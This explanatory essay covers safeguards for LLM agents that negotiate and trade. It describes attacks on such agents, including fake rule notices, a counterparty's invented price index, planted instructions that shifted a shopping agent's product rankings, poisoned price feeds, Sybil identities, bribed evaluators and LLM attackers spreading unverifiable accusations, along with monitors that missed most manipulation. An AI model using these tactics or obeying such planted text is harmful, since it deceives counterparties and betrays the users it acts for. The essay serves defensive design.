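In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers push for a client and still reach a fair result. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, describes the problem as how a machine can be loyal to its client without overriding the other side's interests. Anthropic declined to comment on the report, according to *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

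Anthropic is studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other, according to a person familiar with the work. Open questions include how often an agent should check with its user and how wary it should be of an AI opponent. The company reportedly wants its agents to stay sceptical without becoming paranoid. It has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Such a document could specify whether the user permits bluffing, but it would not help the agent decide whether to believe a supplier's deadline.

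Anthropic's book market is a small example of how an agent's toughness can affect other people. 凤凰网 reports that agents instructed to be tough and ruthless did slightly better for their principals. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their principals had ranked lower so that everyone in the market would get one. By the measures of security used so far, those agents accepted a poor share, although no one had deceived or pressured them. Whether they failed depends on whether their principals would have wanted to be that generous, but a reward based only on the outcome of the trade would always count their generosity as a mistake.

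## Rules outside the model that limit losses

Even a well-trained agent may act on a fake notice. Ordinary code avoids this risk because it does not interpret the counterparty's messages.

### A floor of 40

In the trade game, a day's use of the chip costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer. If the software that carries out the agent's decisions cancels any sale below 40, leaving both sides with zero, no deal can leave the seller worse off than refusing. Without such a rule, five of the six models that Wang and colleagues tested sold below cost on average to the practised buyer.

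The floor does not protect the seller's share of the gain. A buyer who offers exactly 40 keeps the whole surplus of 40, and the seller earns nothing. The practised buyer was already close to this outcome. In one message it offered 40, proposed to close the deal "if 40 truly covers your cost floor", and then still asked for the lowest possible price.

Similar limits are easy to write for the other games:

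| Game | Limit in code | Counterparty's highest average against any model | Most it could earn with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting 100 | accept no share below 30 | 65.00 | 40 |
| Trade | sell for no less than 40 | 60.26 | 40 |
| Joint project | pledge no more than 70 | 70.00 | 40 |
| Auction | bid no more than 30 | 29.15 | almost 30 |

The limit does nothing useful in the auction, where the counterparty profits by getting the agent to bid too little.

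A higher floor can protect the seller's share as well. Suppose buyers' values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 40 to 100. With a floor of 40, the seller averages 15 per buyer if they split the gain evenly, and nothing if every buyer has learned the floor. With a floor of 70, it averages 15 in both cases, because half of the buyers pay 70 and the rest leave. The higher floor reduces the average gain of buyers who would have split evenly from 15 to 7.5. The seller also has to know roughly what its buyers can afford, or it may set a floor that few can pay.

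### Limits that the counterparty can move

The games supply the seller's cost, but a shop's software has to get it from another source. In one message, the practised buyer cited a "GPU Spot Index" that supposedly put the normal price between 18 and 30. A model might reject this claim, but a program that takes its price floor from a false index will apply the wrong floor.

The manipulation can also be gradual. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for agents that trade and pay, describes attackers who shift a price feed in steps that are each too small to look suspicious. It recommends monitoring over days or weeks to detect them.

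A firm's own sales records have the same weakness. Suppose the software sets the floor at 90% of the average price of the last ten sales and updates it after every ten. If that average is 60, the floor starts at 54. A buyer who always pays the floor lowers it to 48.60 after ten purchases, 43.74 after twenty and 39.37 after thirty. By then the floor is below cost, although every sale obeyed the rule. It is safer to base the floor on invoices the firm has already paid, and to let only a person lower it.

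A floor must also cover the whole deal. An agent could charge 40 for one day and add a second day free, or refund half the price a week later. In Anthropic's shop, Seymour Cash gave up revenue through refunds and store credits, which a check on prices alone would have missed. The software should compare all the money coming in with the cost of everything the agent has promised.

### Spending mandates and human approval

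A buyer's agent needs a spending limit. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 so that merchants and payment companies could check such limits too. In the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a "mandate" is a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

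A user who is present sees the final basket and signs both mandates. A user who wants the agent to buy alone signs "open" mandates that contain only conditions, such as two concert tickets near the stage for at most $1,000. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase, and the merchant and payment companies check them against the user's conditions. These checks must run in ordinary code. The screen where the user signs must not depend on an LLM either, because the protocol treats any agent in the process as a potential attacker.

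The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure logins, is now standardising AP2. Its chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, describes how a related format, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, lets merchants, card issuers and payment networks each confirm what the user approved. Such confirmation should make disputes easier to settle, but it does not show that the agent chose well. For example, a seller could talk an agent into paying $1,000 for tickets worth $400 while staying within the mandate.

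Aviv (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, similarly concludes that valid signatures in version 0.2 of the protocol do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone manipulated what the agent saw beforehand. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) had already demonstrated this on a shopping agent that used an earlier version of the protocol and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Instructions planted in material the agent read changed its product rankings in every attempt, without breaking the cryptography.

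A mandate may also reveal the buyer's budget. The payment processor checks the payment against the user's conditions, and AP2 allows a merchant to be its own payment processor. Such a merchant could learn the budget after the price of that purchase is set, then use it to raise the price of the next one.

Human approval can catch purchases that a numerical limit allows. Under AP2, a merchant can send a purchase back to the user for confirmation. This helps when an honest merchant is unsure what the user wants, but a merchant who has just overcharged an agent has no reason to ask. The principal's own software should therefore decide when to involve a person. If it requires approval only for orders above $200, a seller can split a $1,000 order into six smaller ones, so the threshold should apply to the combined total of purchases from the same seller.

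People cannot review everything at the speed agents trade. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose three layers of oversight. Automated monitors flag suspicious activity, a second automated system can freeze a transaction while it gathers evidence, and human experts decide the hardest or most expensive cases. The proposal depends on the monitors detecting problems. In the simulated cryptocurrency exchange described earlier, a judge given one request at a time blocked only 11% of those it classed as coordinated manipulation.

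### Escrow

Escrow protects a party that has agreed to acceptable terms but may not get what the other side promised. A third party holds the payment until the seller delivers. Software can confirm that a file or token was delivered, but someone has to judge whether a report or design is good enough.

Mao and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol, in which an "evaluator" agent judges the work and so decides whether the seller gets paid. A dishonest seller could bribe the evaluator, secretly run it, or register many evaluators under different names. Drawing a panel at random makes this harder. Suppose there are 100 honest evaluators and a seller adds 25 of its own. The seller would control a single randomly chosen evaluator 20% of the time, but a majority of a five-member panel only about 5% of the time. If the seller adds 100 evaluators, both figures rise to 50%. The panel therefore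 helps only if registering evaluators is expensive, for example because each must pay a deposit that it loses for misconduct.

Mao and colleagues consider collusion between evaluators one of their more speculative threats because they found few sources that directly document it. Even an honest evaluator checks only whether the seller kept the agreement, so escrow does not help a buyer who agreed to pay too much.

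### Auctions that reward truthful bids

A marketplace can also choose rules that reduce the need for agents to outguess each other. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies which rules lead self-interested parties to a desired outcome. A set of such rules, called a mechanism, is strategy-proof if no party can do better than to report truthfully, whatever the others do.

The standard example is the second-price auction. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The table shows the gain of an agent that values the item at 30.

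| Highest rival bid | Agent bids 20 | Agent bids 30 | Agent bids 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 25 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 35 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

In a second-price auction, an agent that values the item at 30 should bid 30 whatever it expects from its rivals. Bidding less never lowers the price it pays, but it can lose the item when winning would have been profitable. Bidding more only adds wins at a loss. In a first-price auction, the agent has to guess how low it can bid and still win. Wang and colleagues' counterparty exploited this by suggesting moderate bids and then bidding higher itself. In a second-price auction, the agent could ignore that suggestion and bid 30.

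This works only if the agent knows the real rules. Suppose a rival who also values the item at 30 sends the fake notice that only bids from 0 to 3 are valid. The agent bids 3, and the rival bids 30, wins, and pays 3. The rival gains 27 without having to guess the agent's bid, which it would have to do in a first-price auction.

If the principal knows what the item is worth, the principal's software can simply submit a bid of 30 without consulting the model, because nothing a rival says can change the best bid. If the agent has to estimate the value, a rival can still try to mislead it about that value.

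Strategy-proof rules do not guarantee a profit. If both bidders value the item at 30 and bid truthfully, the winner pays 30 and neither gains anything. The bidders must also trust the auctioneer, who could see a bid of 30 and invent another of 29 to raise the price.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that no mechanism can make every worthwhile trade between one buyer and one seller without a subsidy. But a neutral party can name a price without asking either side for its value or cost, and let each say yes or no. Neither can change the price, so each should accept whenever it would gain. If values and costs are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, a price of 50 realises 75% of the possible gains and gives each side 6.25 on average. The split-the-difference auction realises 84% in equilibrium and gives each side 7.0. The loss from using a fixed price seems modest, given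 that it leaves a practised counterparty no offers to learn from.

### Do LLM agents follow the incentives?

People often misreport their preferences even when honesty is their best strategy. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (June 2026), Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino tested whether LLM agents do the same. In one version of the experiment, five job seekers had to be matched with five companies, and the other versions used students and high schools or parents and nursery schools. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, either negotiated freely or submitted rankings to one of five mechanisms. Everyone knew everyone else's preferences.

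One of the mechanisms, deferred acceptance, works as follows:

1. Each job seeker applies to its first choice.
2. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others.
3. Rejected job seekers apply to their next choice, and companies can drop the applicant they are keeping for a better one.
4. The process ends when there are no more rejections.

If everyone reports truthfully, the result is stable, meaning that no job seeker and company would both prefer each other to their actual partners. Job seekers also cannot gain by submitting a false ranking.

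With deferred acceptance, at least 86% of the matchings were stable in every setting. When agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners, at most 60% were. Free negotiation worked better when job seekers could choose whom to talk to. Nearly every matching was then stable in three settings, but usually far fewer were.

The agents also responded to incentives. In two markets that earlier researchers had tested with people, the agents submitted their true rankings about 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, while people did so about 55% of the time. Under the Boston mechanism, which sometimes rewards false rankings, the agents often misreported, and many got a better partner by doing so.

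The exception was top trading cycles, in which participants exchange priorities in closed loops. Truthful reporting is always a best choice there too, but Gemini's rate of truthful reporting was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under a modified version of deferred acceptance that is not strategy-proof. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the procedure may be too complicated for the model. Agents were also less truthful when the task was worded in terms of jobs rather than schools, even though the rules were the same.

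Some agents named the mechanism or its best strategy in their reasoning, although their instructions mentioned neither. They had presumably learned about these well-known mechanisms in training, which would not help them with rules a marketplace had just invented. Nobody in the experiment lied about the rules, so the high rates of truth-telling show that the agents could follow genuine incentives, but do not show that they would recognise a fake notice.

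### Mediation in a market with cheats

When traders can break their promises, market rules also have to deal with cheating. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, July 2026) compared seven mechanisms against communication alone. Each of the 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to produce and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. The agents bartered, and either party could take the other's goods without delivering its own.

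Each market ran for 200 rounds. Ng and Shen added four attackers after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150. The attackers followed a fixed script and cheated in every trade. The table gives the average honest agent's utility, which is the value of what it consumed minus its costs.

| Mechanism | How it works | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
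| Mediation | neutral software completes the trade for both sides | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | agents drop trading partners and ask for new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | an outside monitor warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | private and public messages | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracting | signed contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
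| Global reputation | a public score for each agent | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Judicial | victims pay a fee to file a complaint | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | agents pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation produced 29% more utility than communication alone. Before the session, the agents voted on how the mediator should handle trades. Each side could then choose whether to hand each trade to the mediator. If both did, neither could keep the other's goods without delivering its own. The service was free, and agents used it for about 58% of trades.

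Mediation was already 13% ahead in the first 50 rounds, so part of its advantage did not depend on the attackers. Its lead grew to 44% in the last 50 rounds, when almost half of the agents were attackers.

Rules that protect honest agents can leave them worse off than cheating would. Four of the seven mechanisms did worse than having none. With contracts, agents completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only communicate. Many refused to sign or let contracts expire, and agents still breached about a fifth of the contracts that came due.

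Ng and Shen then replaced the scripted attackers with LLM attackers and improved their instructions over six versions. In the most damaging version, the attackers told honest agents about a partner's real trades, added accusations that nobody could check, such as that the partner was saving its best offers for someone else, and sent attractive trade proposals as bait. Honest agents traded with each other 28.5% less in rounds 51 to 100. Their total utility fell to 1,350 but stayed positive in every round, so the market did not collapse.

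This 13.3% drop is relative to the market with scripted attackers, not a market without attackers. It is also hard to distinguish from chance, because Ng and Shen ran each version only once and their first version raised utility by 14%. They define robustness partly by comparison with a market under the same attack with no mechanism, but they don't report that comparison. The search also covered only six versions, and the attackers' goal was to cause harm rather than to earn as much as possible.

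Mediation has the same limitation as escrow. It ensures that both sides deliver, but none of the options the agents could vote for includes a check that the terms are good for both.

### Identity and reputation

Some limits depend on knowing who the counterparty is. A cap of ten cheap sales per customer does little if one customer can open a hundred accounts.

A digital identity connects an agent's messages to a cryptographic key, which makes it hard for anyone else to impersonate the agent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest signed credentials and identifiers that agents can use across platforms. A marketplace could certify a seller's record of completed sales, and a buyer elsewhere who trusted that marketplace could check the signature.

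A valid identity does not prove that its owner is honest or has no other identities. Some of the proposed identifiers need no registration, which helps temporary agents but also lets a counterparty create thousands of false identities, known as a Sybil attack. Tomašev and colleagues propose proof of personhood as a defence. Such a system ties an account to one human, for example through an iris scan or connections to people it has already verified. This would make false identities harder to obtain, but a counterparty could still pay people to lend it theirs. Proof of personhood is also a poor fit for firms that have good reasons to run many agents.

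Reputation gives a party that plans to stay in the market a reason to behave well, but false identities weaken it too. In Ng and Shen's market, the score after each trade was

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × outcome,

where the outcome was 1 for a completed trade and 0 for cheating. Everyone started at 1. An agent that cheated once fell to 0.9, while one that could return under a new name would have had a perfect score again. The attackers also joined with a perfect score, which may help explain why reputation did not help.

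Starting newcomers at zero would remove this advantage but hurt honest newcomers. It also would not stop a counterparty from trading with itself, which Mao and colleagues list among the main attacks on reputation systems. Under this formula, 22 sham trades between its own accounts would raise a score from zero to above 0.9. A fee on each trade would make these sham trades more expensive.

Reputation is even less useful against a counterparty that only drives a hard bargain, because a buyer who has found the lowest price a seller will accept, and always pays it on time, deserves a perfect score for reliability.

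### When an attack stops being profitable

Even imperfect defences can protect an agent if they make searching for exploits unprofitable. A profit-seeking counterparty has a reason to search only if

*N* × *g* > *C*,

where *N* is the number of targets on which the exploit works, *g* is the expected extra gain from each, and *C* is the cost of finding it.

The trade game allows a rough estimate. The unpractised counterparty earned 29.10 per deal against GPT-OSS-120B, so 1,200 failed practice negotiations with real shops would cost it about 34,920 in lost earnings. The exploit raised its earnings by 31.16 per deal. A floor of 40 would limit that increase to 10.90.

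Suppose the counterparty can reach 500 shops, and each shop normally repairs its agent after ten bad deals. The other figures in the table are also invented, except the gains per deal.

| Defence | Shops where the exploit works | Deals before repair | Extra gain per deal | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 10 | 31.16 | 155,800 |
| Price floor of 40 | 500 | 10 | 10.90 | 54,500 |
| More diverse agents | 125 | 10 | 31.16 | 38,950 |
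| Quicker repair | 500 | 3 | 31.16 | 46,740 |
| All three | 125 | 3 | 10.90 | 4,088 |

Diversity lowers *N*, and the floor and quicker repair lower *g*. None of the three makes the search unprofitable by itself, but their effects multiply, so together they reduce the gain to about an eighth of the search's cost. A cap on the number of sales to one customer would lower *g* further, provided the customer cannot evade it with false identities.

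These defences do much less if *C* is small. A counterparty that finds an exploit on a rented copy of the model, and can use it against the shops, would still profit if its fees came to less than 4,088. Repairs raise *C* only if the counterparty has to start a new search. In Go, an attacker could slightly vary the old attack instead. The condition also does not protect against someone willing to lose money to harm the shop.

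A price floor can also slow repair. Any accounting system can flag a sale at 20 as a loss, but a sale at the floor of 40 looks like an ordinary deal with a thin margin. A firm with a floor should therefore also track how close to it each customer buys, and investigate if a growing number pay exactly the minimum.
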